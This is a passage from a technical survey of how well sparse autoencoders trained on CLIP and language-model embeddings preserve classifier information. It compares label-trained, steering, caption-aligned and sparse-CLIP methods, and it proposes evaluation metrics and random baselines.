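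Next, they used gradient descent to find, for each steering vector, a small set of SAE atoms whose weighted sum had a high cosine similarity to the vector. About 20 atoms were enough for most of the steering effect. Individual neurons formed a worse dictionary. Another language model rated the effect, and its ratings agreed closely with human ratings.

This is good evidence that the dictionary's atoms can be combined to form class directions, and the test avoids comparing atoms with filters. But gradient descent chose the 20 atoms, whereas the SAE's encoder activates only about five latents per token on average. An atom that would help represent a class may therefore stay inactive when the model processes an image of that class. The combined code of many image tokens can include more atoms, so the test does not show whether useful atoms are lost in this way.

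Rajaram and colleagues also replaced vectors in the model with the SAE's reconstructions. Accuracy on three sets of questions about images fell slightly when they replaced only the image tokens' vectors, but almost to chance when they replaced every token's. They attribute the larger drop to the difference between the captions used in training and the multiple-choice questions in the test. A substitution test of the same SAE can therefore give very different results depending on which vectors we replace.

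They also found a result relevant to text-based heads: steering vectors made from class names, rather than from images, worked no better than random vectors. The language model represents "pizza" in text and pizza in a picture too differently for one to replace the other. Similarly, prompts could not produce the direction for left and right that was present in CLIP's image representations.

Experiments on language models are less favourable to small groups of latents. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tried to predict when GPT-2 Small would fail to name the right person in sentences about one person giving something to another. The best single SAE latent predicted failures with an AUC of 0.839, while a classifier that read all 768 activations without an SAE reached 0.929. The classifier had an advantage because it used 768 numbers instead of one, but the paper concludes only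 that the SAE helps people see the signal and is not a useful compression of it.

A learned dictionary may not be necessary. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a dictionary from a language model's unembedding matrix, the classification head that scores every possible next word. Its 16,000 entries came from weights alone, without any training to reconstruct activations. When sparse probes were given between 1 and 50 latents, this dictionary kept 92% to 100% of the above-chance accuracy of an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, and equalled it at 50 latents.

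In CLIP, the nearest equivalent is SpLiCE, whose atoms also come from text rather than from reconstruction. Both methods build the dictionary from directions the model already uses to score words, and both preserve much of the information needed for classification. A trained SAE can also keep this information, since the Gemma SAE did at least as well as the matrix. The SpLiCE and matrix results suggest that minimising reconstruction error is not what makes a dictionary useful to a classifier.

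Language models also allow a cleaner test of whether reconstruction error determines what survives, because one can hold the model, data and sparsity nearly constant. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* compared pairs of SAEs for GPT-2 Small that differed only in their training loss. Reconstruction errors within each pair differed by at most 0.31%. Linear readouts were then refitted to each SAE's reconstructions, and the gap between their predictions and those on the original activations differed by 10.6% to 11.4% within pairs. The mismatch between reconstruction error and readout preservation that the paper proved possible therefore also occurs in trained SAEs, although it was moderate here.

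How much SAEs lose on CLIP is uncertain mainly for sparse codes. At an FVU of 0.01 or less, a trained probe makes almost the same predictions on the reconstruction as on the original, but these SAEs use hundreds or thousands of latents. SAEs that people might hope to interpret use far fewer, such as the 64 that *Beyond Interpretability* allows for class tokens in ViT-B/32. An SAE with about 307 latents and an FVU of 0.172 changed 7% of the probe's predictions, so a strict limit of 64 would probably change more.

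## Training the dictionary with labels, image-text pairs or a contrastive loss

If an SAE loses a classifier direction because its loss gives that direction too little weight, the direct remedy is to add weight. We can pass the reconstruction error through the centred head $\tilde W$, square the result, multiply it by a constant $\beta$ and add it to the loss:

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\beta\,\|\tilde W(x-\hat x)\|^2=(x-\hat x)^\top\left(I+\beta\,\tilde W^\top\tilde W\right)(x-\hat x)$$

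The added term is the head-weighted error. Ordinary training uses the identity matrix $I$, which weights errors in every direction equally. The new matrix multiplies the penalty for an error along a unit vector $u$ by $1+\beta\|\tilde W u\|^2$. Centring the head keeps the added term from penalising errors that raise all class scores equally.

In the two-axis example, brightness has a variance of 0.98, the class axis has a variance of 0.02, and the SAE has a single atom. Suppose the head uses only the class axis, with weight 1, so that $\tilde W^\top\tilde W=uu^\top$. Leaving out brightness adds 0.98 to the loss, and leaving out the class axis adds $0.02(1+\beta)$. The atom aligns with the class axis only if $\beta$ exceeds 48. Below that value, accuracy stays at 50%, even though the loss now includes the head.

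The threshold on $\beta$ depends on the head's scale. For a zero-shot head with $t=100$ and two prompts that have a cosine similarity of 0.8, $\tilde W^\top\tilde W$ is $2{,}000\,uu^\top$, where $u$ points along the difference between the prompts. If $u$ is the class axis, any $\beta$ above 0.024 is enough.

Apart from the fixed length of the atoms, training with the weighted loss is the same as multiplying the embeddings by the square root of $I+\beta\tilde W^\top\tilde W$ and training an ordinary SAE on the result. Directions still compete for atoms and active latents, but with different variances. The weighted loss also helps preserve the class score, including any low-variance coordinate that the classifier uses to cancel noise, but only for the classifier head used in the loss. A zero-shot head built from text prompts can't separate left from right, so weighting the error by it would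 not help an SAE keep the left-right direction that a probe can find.

The idea of training an SAE on its downstream effects comes from the end-to-end SAEs that Braun and colleagues introduced for language models in 2024. Work on CLIP has mostly used other signals, such as class labels, image-caption pairs and contrastive losses.

### Assigning latents to classes

*ClasSAE* trains an SAE together with a feature-class matrix $M$, which has a row for each latent and a column for each class. Each entry $M_{jc}$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the method assigns latent $j$ to class $c$. The entries have a fixed total, so assigning a latent to one class leaves less for other assignments. Latents have 40 classes on average, but a specialised latent can have one and a general latent many more.

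Let $S$ be the set of latents that are active for an image. The score of class $c$ is their average assignment to that class:

$$s_c=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j\in S}M_{jc}$$

If eight latents are active, and the matrix fully assigns six of them to "malamute" and five to "husky", the scores are 0.75 and 0.63. The score ignores how strongly each latent fires, so one very large activation cannot determine it alone. The agreement loss applies a softmax to the scores and is lower when the correct class has a higher probability. Training can lower this loss by changing the matrix, or by changing the encoder so that malamute photos activate different latents. During training, soft weights replace the all-or-nothing selection of latents because gradients cannot pass through a hard selection.

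The experiments use CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings of ImageNet, 16,384 atoms and a target of 380 active latents. Two versions of ClasSAE use BatchTopK with different gradients, and a third uses an L1 penalty. ClasSAE assigns each image to the class with the highest $s_c$, without training a separate classifier. The other SAEs get a similar matrix after training, based on how much more often each latent fires for a class than overall. The last two columns come from targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing a class's latents harms only that class's probe.

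| SAE | Variance explained | Accuracy from active latents | Perturbation score, 20 latents | Perturbation score, 600 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 97.3% | 0.2% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| TopK | 97.0% | 61.1% | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Standard (ReLU and L1 penalty) | 89.9% | 76.0% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| ClasSAE, shuffled labels | 97.7% | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| ClasSAE, soft gradients | 93.4% | 75.0% | 0.08 | 0.51 |
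| ClasSAE, ordinary gradients | 91.0% | 78.9% | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| ClasSAE, L1 penalty | 86.4% | 79.9% | 0.01 | 0.47 |

Training with labels makes the reconstruction worse. ClasSAE with soft gradients leaves 6.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 2.7% for BatchTopK. A control trained the same way but with shuffled labels leaves only 2.3% unexplained, so the increase comes from the class information. The control's accuracy is at chance, so ClasSAE's good results depend on real classes.

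The standard SAE classifies slightly better than ClasSAE with soft gradients, although it was trained without labels and reconstructs less well. The paper takes this as a sign that reconstruction and class separation compete. The other rows suggest that accuracy measures only how well the matrix can identify classes from which latents are active. BatchTopK and TopK explain almost the same share of the variance, but their accuracies differ by 61 points. Zaigrajew and colleagues' probe kept nearly all its predictions at an FVU of 0.011, so a BatchTopK SAE with an FVU of 0.027 is very unlikely to have lost the classes, even though the matrix fails to identify them. An L1 penalty may make the set of active latents more informative, since the version with the penalty has the highest accuracy both with and without labels. These accuracies don't show whether a zero-shot head or a probe would do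 better on ClasSAE's reconstructions.

The perturbation scores reverse between 20 and 600 latents because of how the matrix assigns latents to classes. With 16,384 latents and 40 classes per latent, each of the 1,000 classes has about 655 latents on average. Removing 20 of them therefore barely affects the class, while removing 600 eliminates most of its latents. The paper treats the low scores at 20 as an artefact of choosing that number, but they are a real disadvantage for someone who hopes to recognise a class from a few latents.

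ClasSAE works well for deleting a class. In an unlearning test with a single classifier for all classes, weakening a target class's latents reduced accuracy on that class by at least 80 points more than a control that shuffled the edit strengths among the same latents. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 0.2 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.5 for the standard SAE.

### Steering embeddings towards their class

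*Beyond Interpretability* keeps the original vector and uses the SAE only to adjust it. Its method, Visual Sparse Steering, trains a TopK SAE on the final-layer class tokens of unlabelled images from the dataset in question. For each test image it multiplies the active latents by $\gamma>1$, decodes them, subtracts the normal reconstruction, and adds $\lambda$ times the difference to the original vector. With $\alpha=\lambda(\gamma-1)$, the result is

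$$x+\alpha(\hat x-b_D)=x+\alpha(x-b_D)+\alpha(\hat x-x)$$

which the method then rescales to the length of $x$. The bias $b_D$ is close to the mean of the training images. Steering therefore moves an image away from the average image and adds $\alpha$ times the SAE's error.

If the reconstruction is perfect, the SAE's atoms no longer matter, and steering amounts to subtracting part of the mean and rescaling. In the final embedding, subtracting one vector from every image shifts each class's score by the same amount for every image. This holds only approximately for the class token, which still passes through a normalisation and a projection, but some of the benefit may come from correcting a bias towards certain classes. Subtracting the mean without an SAE would test this.

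The paper compares steering with reconstruction, which makes it one of the few tests of a zero-shot head on sparse reconstructions. These are the accuracies for CLIP ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100, the bird dataset CUB-200 and Tiny-ImageNet:

| Vector given to the rest of the model | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.1% | 51.8% | 56.6% |
| Reconstruction | 58.2% | 48.1% | 36.3% |
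| Reconstruction, latents multiplied by 1.5 | 62.7% | 49.4% | 39.5% |
| Original, steered | 64.5% | 52.7% | 58.1% |

Reconstruction lowers accuracy by 3 to 4 points on two datasets and by 20 on the third. For ViT-B/16 the losses are 0.5, 3.6 and 6.2 points. Multiplying the same latents by 1.5 recovers 4.5 points on CIFAR-100, so some of the loss in accuracy is not due to lost information. Steering raises accuracy above the original on all three datasets. It also adds 1.1 to 4.1 points with ViT-B/16 and 0.9 to 1.8 with ViT-L/14. With an SAE trained on each dataset, steering raised ViT-B/32's accuracy on six further datasets.

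Uniform steering strengthens every active latent, including those for the background. To estimate how much better a selective method could be, the paper finds the 50 training images most similar to the test image according to DINOv2. It splits them into those with the group's most common label and those with other labels, and steers along the difference between their average codes. The labels are either the true ones or CLIP's own predictions. The paper also does the same with the average CLIP vectors, without an SAE:

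| Steering for ViT-B/32 | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All active latents | 64.5% | 52.7% | 58.1% |
| Predicted labels, SAE | 77.1% | 52.8% | 72.1% |
| Predicted labels, no SAE | 77.2% | 47.9% | 74.1% |
| True labels, SAE | 82.0% | 58.8% | 73.3% |
| True labels, no SAE | 81.9% | 56.4% | 80.4% |

With true labels, selective steering improves on zero-shot CLIP by up to 21 points, with ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100. The paper concludes that useful latents exist but are hard to select, which it calls the gap between what matters for reconstruction and what matters for the task. The results without an SAE weaken this conclusion, because the gains are similar on CIFAR-100 and larger on Tiny-ImageNet. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the neighbours that DINOv2 found and from their labels. The SAE has a clearer advantage on birds, where steering with predicted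 labels but no SAE does worse than zero-shot CLIP.

In a more extreme test, the paper averages the codes of the ten images per class that CLIP classifies most confidently, then steers each test image towards its true class. Accuracy reaches 97.5% on CIFAR-100 and 91.0% on CUB-200. Because the steering uses the true label, these results show only that the dictionary can express directions that move an image into the right class. Similar classes have similar directions. Those for beetles and cockroaches have a cosine similarity of 0.91, compared with an average of 0.23.

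The same paper then uses labels to train the SAE. It adds a penalty on the distance between an image's code and the average code of its class:

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+w\,\|z-\bar z_{\text{class}}\|^2$$

This raises steered accuracy for ViT-B/32 on CIFAR-100 from 64.5% to 70.6%. Elsewhere it changes little, with gains of at most half a point and a loss of 0.2 points for ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet. A larger weight $w$ improves accuracy on CIFAR-100 but makes reconstruction worse:

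| Weight $w$ | FVU | Steered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 68.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 70.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 70.6% |
| 2.0 | 0.57 | 70.8% |

The paper labels these results ViT-B/16, but the accuracies match its figures for ViT-B/32. Nearly all the gain comes by $w=0.5$, while the FVU keeps rising after that. The penalty alone does not separate classes, because it would be zero if every image had the same code, so the reconstruction term has to keep them apart. An FVU of 0.57 does little harm here because steering adds to the original vector, which still contains whatever the SAE lost. A head that received only the reconstruction would lose that information.

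This work also uses FVU to check whether an image is safe to steer. An SAE trained on the three datasets together had an FVU of about 0.21 on CIFAR-100, where steering ViT-B/32 gained 3.6 points, and about 1.93 on CUB-200, where it lost 3.0. The method therefore skips steering for any image whose FVU exceeds a threshold. On photos of aircraft, a dataset the SAE had not seen, this prevents a loss of 6.3 points by leaving at least 99.8% of the images unsteered. The check is less reliable on other unfamiliar datasets. It blocks steering on at least 97% of food photos, where steering would have helped slightly, and allows it on 54% to 92% of satellite images, where steering hurts.

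### Training on the classifier's mistakes

In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) first trained an SAE with 49,152 latents on the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder. They then trained a network to predict labels from the latents. The labels recorded whether CLIP classified an image correctly and, if not, whether the image was ordinary, corrupted or adversarial. Finally, they fine-tuned the SAE and the network together on the sum of their losses.

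The latents became more specific to object classes, even though none of these labels names an object. For each latent, Ma and colleagues took the ten ImageNet images that activated it most and calculated the entropy of their classes. The average fell from 2.598 to 1.955, which in bits is like going from six equally common classes to four. They also inspected the latents with the highest mean activation. The share whose images showed a consistent class rose from 18.6% to 25.5% among the top 5% of latents, and from 23.8% to 44.1% among the top 1%. The reconstruction error rose by about a quarter, from 0.0015 to 0.0019, though they call the effect minimal.

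A likely reason is that class-specific latents help to predict errors. In the fine-tuned SAE, 703 of the 1,000 latents most often active on correctly classified images were class-specific, compared with 586 of the 1,000 most often active on ordinary images that CLIP got wrong. Fine-tuning also raised the AUROC for predicting errors on ImageNet from 70.2% to 81.4%. The experiment does not test how well CLIP itself classifies from the reconstructions, so it is unclear whether a more class-specific dictionary preserves more of what the head uses.

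### Using image-caption pairs

Captions provide a signal about content without class labels. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* starts from what it calls the iso-energy assumption. If images and captions share a concept, its latent should have the same average square in both:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\left[z_j^2\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{captions}}\left[z_j^2\right]$$

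A latent for "dog" should have equal energy on matched images and captions, while a latent for badly cropped photos need not. The paper builds this assumption into an SAE by rewarding high cosine similarity between the code of an image and the code of its caption. The reward has a small weight, around 0.0001, so reconstruction remains the main goal. Identical codes would guarantee equal energy, but codes can differ and still have equal energy, so the reward is a stronger condition than the assumption. The SAE uses matching pursuit, which chooses one atom at a time and subtracts what that atom explains before choosing the next.

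The paper tested the method on artificial embeddings generated from known atoms, with 20 atoms active in each embedding. Some atoms were specific to one modality and others were shared. In one dataset, each shared atom pointed in the same direction in both modalities, as the assumption requires. On this dataset, the ordinary SAE recovered the true pattern of atom use with a matching accuracy of 0.29, and the aligned SAE reached 0.52. In another dataset, each shared atom pointed in different directions in the two modalities, and both SAEs reached about 0.82.

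All these SAEs explained at least 99% of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct its data almost perfectly with a largely wrong dictionary, even when an SAE could describe that data exactly. On the second dataset, the reward did not force the SAE to merge atoms that are really separate, at least at this weight. However, the aligned SAE is far from perfect when the assumption holds, and there is no list of true atoms to compare against for real embeddings.

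The paper trained both kinds of SAE on CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 embeddings, with 20 active latents. Alignment reduced the explained variance from 85.9% to 83.7% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and made no real difference for SigLIP 2. It had a much larger effect on which latents contribute to the similarity between an image and its caption. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the ratio of similarity from latents active in both modalities to similarity from latents active in only one rose from 0.33 to 4.2. Papadimitriou and colleagues had found that ordinary SAEs use mostly different latents for an image and its caption. Since both kinds of dictionary reconstruct the embeddings almost equally well, we cannot use reconstruction to decide which describes them better.

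Shared latents would make a zero-shot head easier to explain, because the latents for a photo of a dog could also appear in the code of the prompt "a photo of a dog". The paper reports that removing the single-modality latents nearly closes the modality gap while preserving retrieval and zero-shot performance. However, the separation is not complete for every model. For CLIP ViT-B/32, removing them still lowered retrieval recall by 0.125 with the aligned SAE, compared with 0.224 with the ordinary one. These tests start from reconstructions, so they do not measure the information already lost in reconstruction.

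### Building sparsity into contrastive training

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) dropped reconstruction and trained a new CLIP model with sparse embeddings, still using CLIP's contrastive loss. They made two changes to the usual architecture. They added a ReLU after the final projection, which makes every coordinate zero or positive, and they made the projection 72 times wider, which gives 55,296 dimensions for ViT-L/14.

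With a contrastive loss, a ReLU can produce sparse embeddings without a sparsity penalty. Two vectors with no negative coordinates have zero similarity only if no coordinate is active in both, so pushing mismatched pairs apart encourages the image and caption in each such pair to use different coordinates. The ReLU also gives individual coordinates a meaning they lack in ordinary CLIP, where rotating all image and text embeddings together leaves every similarity unchanged.

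In small trials with ViT-B/32 and 15 million pairs, the ReLU and the extra width were both necessary. The ReLU alone reduced accuracy, and extra width alone did not help. Forcing sparsity from the start with TopK or an L1 penalty gave clearly lower accuracy than the ReLU, which let sparsity develop gradually. A lower cap on the scale $t$ made the embeddings sparser, which Qin and colleagues could not fully explain.

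They then trained full-size models on 2.2 billion pairs, along with an ordinary dense model for comparison:

| ViT-L/14 model | Active coordinates | ImageNet | Average of six general benchmarks | Average of six fine-grained benchmarks | Finding the image for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 78.0% | 75.1% | 80.4% | 45.5% |
| Sparse, $t$ capped at 50 | 0.66% | 77.1% | 75.6% | 81.0% | 43.7% |
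| Sparse, $t$ capped at 40 | 0.47% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 79.9% | 41.8% |

The percentages of active coordinates correspond to about 365 and 260 coordinates per embedding. Zero-shot classification accuracy changes little, falling by about one point on ImageNet and rising slightly on average across other datasets for the less sparse model. Retrieval accuracy falls more. Qin and colleagues suggest that this is because sparse embeddings concentrate on the main subject of a picture, while the captions in the retrieval test often mention several subjects. For comparison, replacing CLIP ViT-B/32 activations with reconstructions from one of the *Prisma* SAEs lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.6 points on average across the fine-grained datasets.

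Sparse CLIP also removes the mismatch between atoms and head weights. A class score is $t\sum_j x_j y_{c,j}$, where $x_j$ and $y_{c,j}$ are the image's and the prompt's values for coordinate $j$. Only coordinates active in both contribute, and none can lower the score. The head uses the sparse code directly, without a decoder, so no reconstruction error can change the prediction.

The wider projection increases the image encoder's parameter count by 14%, and Qin and colleagues leave open whether the gains come from the added parameters or from the sparsity. They also note that findings from their sparse models do not transfer directly to existing dense ones. The method is useful to someone who can train a new model, but it cannot explain what the original CLIP represents.

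*Beyond Matryoshka* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a contrastive loss to a TopK SAE on a frozen encoder, in a method called contrastive sparse representation. The reconstruction loss keeps the code faithful to the original embedding, and the contrastive loss makes the codes of different inputs less similar. The method is meant to speed up search, since comparing two codes with 32 active latents takes much less computation than comparing two 2,048-dimensional vectors.

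In their main ImageNet experiments, Wen and colleagues use a ResNet-50 encoder, not CLIP, and classify each image by the label of its nearest neighbour. They report that 4 to 16 active latents can preserve the performance of a 2,048-dimensional dense embedding. With the same amount of computation for search, their method performs 9% better on ImageNet than embeddings trained to work when truncated. This suggests that very sparse codes can hold class information when training rewards distinguishing images. The contrastive term does not use class labels, so it pushes apart two photos of the same breed as well as photos of different animals. The reconstruction term therefore has to preserve what the breed has in common.

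### The objection to training on known classes

People often train SAEs to find features they did not expect. A dictionary trained on class labels is less likely to represent features the labels leave out, and it may hide a shortcut by assigning it to a class. Dreyer and colleagues found hue latents in an SAE trained without labels, and these showed that their skin lesion classifier relied on a red hue. A loss like ClasSAE's would have rewarded assigning those latents to "not melanoma", since the hue helps to predict that label. A reader of those assignments could then mistake the hue for a property of harmless lesions.

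A related worry is that the training creates the structure later found in the SAE, since it rewards the SAE for having latents for the 1,000 classes. Comparing ClasSAE's matrix with one calculated independently from validation images partly addresses this. The average cosine similarity between their rows is 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.56 for the standard SAE and 0.02 for ClasSAE with shuffled labels. The assignments therefore reflect real structure in the embeddings of new images.

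Shuffled labels are an easy control, however, because the embeddings contain no information about them. A harder control would divide the ImageNet classes at random into two groups of 500 and train on the group labels. In 768 dimensions, a plane can almost always separate 1,000 class means into any two groups, so an SAE could probably learn latents for the groups that also work on new images. That would not be a reason to say that CLIP represents either group as a feature. Latents that match the labels on new images show that the embeddings contain the label information, which a probe could also show, but not that CLIP organises its embeddings by those labels.

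*ClasSAE* replies that many uses start from a concept the user can name in advance, such as a category to delete or a bias to reduce. With an ordinary SAE, the user has to search for that concept after training and may find it split across several latents, mixed with other concepts or missing. For these uses, the edit needs to change the intended class and little else, whether or not CLIP would have divided its embeddings the way the labels do. This argument is weaker when the goal is to find out why a classifier fails, because the cause may be something nobody thought to label.

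## How to evaluate a decomposition against a classifier

An SAE that reconstructs embeddings well may still break a classifier, and an SAE that preserves every prediction may have latents that nobody can interpret. These are separate matters, so each claim about an SAE needs a test that could prove it wrong:

| Claim | Test that could refute it |
|---|---|
| The SAE reconstructs embeddings well | FVU on held-out images |
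| A given head still works on the reconstructions | Head-weighted error and substitution test |
| The reconstructions still contain the class information | A new probe trained on the reconstructions |
| A few latents represent the class | Sparse-probe curve, compared with a random dictionary |
| Those latents affect only that class | Targeted probe perturbation |
| People can recognise what a latent represents | Concept annotations and edited images |
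| The latent is not an accident of one training run | The same edit with an SAE trained from another seed |

### Errors in the embedding and in the class scores

The FVU compares the SAE with a model that returns the mean embedding for every image. This matters for CLIP because its embeddings share a large common component. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.52 between the CLIP ViT-B/32 vectors of different images. If a model always returned the mean, the average cosine similarity between its output and the original embeddings would therefore be about 0.72 (the square root of 0.52), but its FVU would be 1.

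The head-weighted error can be turned into a fraction in the same way. We divide it by the value it would have if every image got the mean embedding:

$$\mathrm{HWE}=\frac{\sum_i\|\tilde W(x_i-\hat x_i)\|^2}{\sum_i\|\tilde W(x_i-\bar x)\|^2}$$

HWE is the FVU of the centred class scores. If it equals the FVU of the embeddings, the SAE loses the same share of the variance in both. If it is much larger, the error is concentrated in directions the head uses.

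The substitution test puts the reconstructions into the head. Let $p_{i,c}$ be the probability of class $c$ for the original embedding of image $i$, and $\hat p_{i,c}$ the probability for its reconstruction. Besides accuracy, we can measure how often the predicted class stays the same and how far the probabilities move:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac1n\sum_i \mathbf 1\!\left[\arg\max_c p_{i,c}=\arg\max_c\hat p_{i,c}\right],\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_c p_{i,c}\log\frac{p_{i,c}}{\hat p_{i,c}}$$

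The two-axis example, with a variance of 0.98 for brightness and 0.02 for the class axis, shows how these scores differ. Suppose the dog logit minus the cat logit is 30 times the class coordinate, so an average dog gets a probability of 98.5%. The KL column is for images at their class means:

| Reconstruction | FVU | HWE | Accuracy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness atom only | 0.02 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.62 |
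| Brightness and class atoms, one active | 0.02 | 0.99 | 75% | 1.02 |
| Four combination atoms, one active | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 100% | 0 |
| Brightness exact, class coordinate shrunk to a tenth | 0.016 | 0.81 | 100% | 0.43 |

With the brightness atom alone, FVU is only 0.02, but the head-weighted error is 1.0 and accuracy is at chance. Adding the class atom raises accuracy to 75% but worsens the KL divergence, because the head now assigns high probability to the wrong class for the bright dogs instead of giving the classes roughly equal probability on every image. FVU can also be low despite large errors when one component dominates the variance, as in some language models.

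A large head-weighted error does not always change predictions, as the last row shows. The metric weights an error on an easy image the same as one near a decision boundary. It also sums over all classes, so in a head with 1,000 classes, losing the distinction between two of them may barely change the total. To test a single pair of classes, we can replace $\tilde W$ with the difference between its rows for those two classes.

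Accuracy has the opposite weakness, because it can stay the same while the scores change substantially. In the shrunken reconstruction, the probability of an average dog falls from 98.5% to 60%, but no prediction changes. Such a classifier would make more mistakes if the images became slightly harder. Accuracy also stays the same when new mistakes offset corrected ones. If reconstruction corrects 30 mistakes among 1,000 images and introduces 30 others, at most 94% of its predictions agree with the original classifier's.

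KL divergence detects both changes, but it also rises when reconstructions are merely too short. Rescaling them to length 1 and measuring again separates this effect from errors in direction.

These scores all use the original head, so a poor result doesn't prove that the reconstructions have lost the class information. For example, a constant offset can ruin the head's predictions even though subtracting it would restore them. Training a new probe on the reconstructions tests whether some linear classifier can still use the information.

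### Reading a class from a few latents

A sparse-probe curve measures how well a classifier can recognise a class from $k$ latents as $k$ grows. A common method ranks the latents by the difference in their average activation between images of class $c$ and other images,

$$\left|\,\mathbb E[z_j\mid c]-\mathbb E[z_j\mid \text{not }c]\,\right|$$

and trains a logistic regression on the top $k$. The images for choosing latents must be separate from the test images, and the test set needs equal numbers from the class and from outside it. Otherwise, a probe for one ImageNet class could reach 99.9% accuracy by always answering no.

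In the two-axis example, the dictionary of four combinations gives 75% accuracy with one latent and 100% with two, because "bright dog" alone misses dark dogs and adding "dark dog" covers them. The substitution test gives 100% for this dictionary, so it cannot detect that the class is split between two latents.

The far end of the curve, where the probe reads every latent, says little about interpretability. Even a random matrix with more rows than the embedding has dimensions preserves all linear information, although none of its outputs has a meaning. A dense probe is still useful for detecting losses. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* trained such probes on 100 ImageNet classes. The ranges for TopK SAEs cover three dictionary sizes:

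| Encoder | Accuracy, original vectors | Variance explained, 10 active latents | Accuracy, 10 active latents | Variance explained, 64 active latents | Accuracy, 64 active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 89.8% | 70–71% | 68–72% | 89–90% | 87% |
| DINOv3 | 93.1% | 68–72% | 90% | 72–76% | 92% |
| BLIP2 (image and text) | 96.5% | 65–67% | 89–91% | 79–83% | 95% |

With ten active latents, the SAEs explain about the same share of the variance for CLIP and DINOv3, but probe performance drops by around 20 points for CLIP and only 3 for DINOv3. SAEs with the same fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) can therefore lose very different amounts of class information on two encoders. For CLIP, the probe's inputs are the latents of an SAE on the class token, so the result does not directly measure what a zero-shot head would lose. Fitting also stopped after 25 iterations for every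 probe, which may explain part of the difference.

Targeted probe perturbation tests whether the latents for a class affect only that class. It starts with a separate probe for each of $K$ classes. Let $\Delta_{cc'}$ be the fall in accuracy of the probe for class $c'$ after we delete the $N$ latents most relevant to class $c$. The score is

$$\mathrm{TPP}(N)=\frac1K\sum_c\Delta_{cc}-\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{c\neq c'}\Delta_{cc'}$$

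If deleting a class's latents lowers the accuracy of that class's probe by 30 points and that of the other probes by 2 points on average, the score is 0.28. ClasSAE scored lower than a standard SAE when $N$, the number of deleted latents, was 20 and higher when it was 600, so a fair report gives the score for a range of $N$.

Searching the dictionary for an atom with high cosine similarity to a row of the classifier head does not replace these tests, because the atom is a pattern and the row is a filter.

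### Controls for a good score

The best latent in a large dictionary may separate a class by chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 512 dimensions, the one closest to a given class direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.18 with it. So we need to know how well a dictionary would score if training had found no meaningful directions.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this by freezing parts of an SAE at their random starting values and training the rest. These results are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active, on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. The causal editing test swaps latents between two words, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", and measures whether this changes one fact the model gives about the city without changing others.

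| SAE | Variance explained | Probe accuracy, one latent | Probe accuracy, five latents | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random atoms, frozen | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Atoms kept near their random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder, frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen random decoder explains half as much variance as the trained SAE, but a probe on its best latent still reaches 76% of the trained SAE's above-chance accuracy. A single-latent accuracy of 0.72 is therefore weak evidence that training found a direction for the concept. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores partly to dictionary size, because with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any concept.

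The data don't fully support their abstract's claim that the baselines match trained SAEs. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 single-latent probe comparisons, and the gaps were larger with five latents. The atoms "near their random start" could also move considerably. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it could still have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to that start.

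Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent, which supports the earlier argument that SAEs may miss rare classes. The features were independent of each other, unlike the contents of real images.

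Their comparison on CLIP is less decisive. They compared the *Prisma* SAEs for four layers of ViT-B/32 with randomly weighted copies by looking at ImageNet images that activated rarely used latents to different degrees. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 had a clearer theme than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They did not score the latents or examine the final embedding, so the comparison doesn't show how far a trained SAE for CLIP would beat a random one at recognising classes.

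Principal component analysis (PCA) is another useful baseline. For reconstruction, we can keep as many components as the SAE has active latents, and for sparse probes, we can use the same number of components as latents. The reconstruction comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because its choice of atoms also carries information. Specifying 32 atoms out of 16,384 takes about 330 bits, roughly as much as ten extra coefficients at 32-bit precision.

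A small dictionary can compete with an SAE. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data are least Gaussian. ICA finds at most one direction per dimension, so its dictionary is not overcomplete. On three language models, it consistently outperformed PCA in sparse probing and was competitive with public SAEs. It outperformed the SAEs in targeted probe perturbation with small to medium numbers of deleted components. An SAE for CLIP should also outperform ICA before its success is credited to the overcomplete dictionary.

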